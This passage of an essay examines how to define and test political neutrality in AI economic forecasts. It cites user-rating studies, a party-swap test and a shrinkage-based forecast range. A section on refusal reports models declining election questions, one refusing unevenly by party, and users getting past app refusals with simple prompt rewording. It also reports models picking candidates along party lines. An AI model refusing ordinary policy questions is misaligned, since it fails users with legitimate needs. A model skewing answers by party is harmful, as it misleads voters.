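Much of the disagreement about neutral AI comes from different definitions of neutrality. Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally well. Another approach is to ask users whether an answer seems slanted. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

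Users' opinions are a reasonable guide when a dispute is mainly about values, as with the death penalty, but a poor guide to growth forecasts. Americans' expectations for the national economy change sharply when the presidency changes parties, so a forecast that seems fair to a Republican one year may seem slanted the next, even if the number is the same. People also trusted answers with words like "balance" and "complex," which a model can add to any forecast without making it more accurate. Hall accepts that what users see as neutral may not be factually correct, and that some facts should outweigh perceptions of slant.

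A rule that only requires accuracy is hard to enforce. If it takes 98 years under each party to detect a modest bias, a developer can defend almost any party gap as accurate. Equal treatment is much easier to check, since an auditor can run a swap test today. This is a good reason to require evidence for any gap. A forecaster can start by assuming that the parties would produce the same growth, then depart from that only as far as the evidence about their policies justifies. The shrinkage formula does this when its starting point is a difference of zero.

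A forecaster treats both parties equally by applying the same method to each. It should use the same data, be equally skeptical of their promises, and require equally strong evidence for good and bad effects. It should then choose the numbers it expects to be most accurate, even if they differ between the parties. User ratings can help improve the explanation, for instance by revealing loaded words, but they should not change the forecast.

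### Refusing to forecast

A model can avoid showing a party gap by refusing to forecast under any named party. Refusal keeps a company with more than a billion users from influencing an election with a number nobody can check. It also makes sense when the question has no good answer, such as when neither candidate has announced a policy. Claude and Gemini refused to take part in the Harris and Trump test in 2024.

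But refusing to answer doesn't remove a model's lean, and users can often get around the refusal. The research studio Convovo asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

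The ordinary apps refused the question. But simple changes to the prompt later produced recommendations that largely matched the earlier results, according to the Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). A refusal in an app is therefore no evidence that the underlying model is neutral, though these were voting recommendations and don't show that either model's economic forecasts are biased.

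Declining to recommend a candidate also rules out far less than declining to forecast. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude, while about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A model that refused every question about the effects of a government's plans would fail many people who only wanted to understand a policy. It would also have to refuse equally for both parties, which Claude 3 Haiku failed to do when asked about opinions of Harris and Trump.

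Giving a range is usually better than refusing. A forecaster who doubts that presidents matter much, and who removes the half of the historical growth gap that looks like luck, would expect growth to be 0.16 points higher under a Democrat. The same assumptions ($\tau=0.3$ and $s=0.64$) give that estimate a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\tau s}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\approx0.27.$$

The 95 percent range therefore runs from about 0.4 points in the Republicans' favor to 0.7 points in the Democrats' favor. The user can see from this that the record doesn't settle which party would produce faster growth, but that a difference of 2 points is very unlikely.
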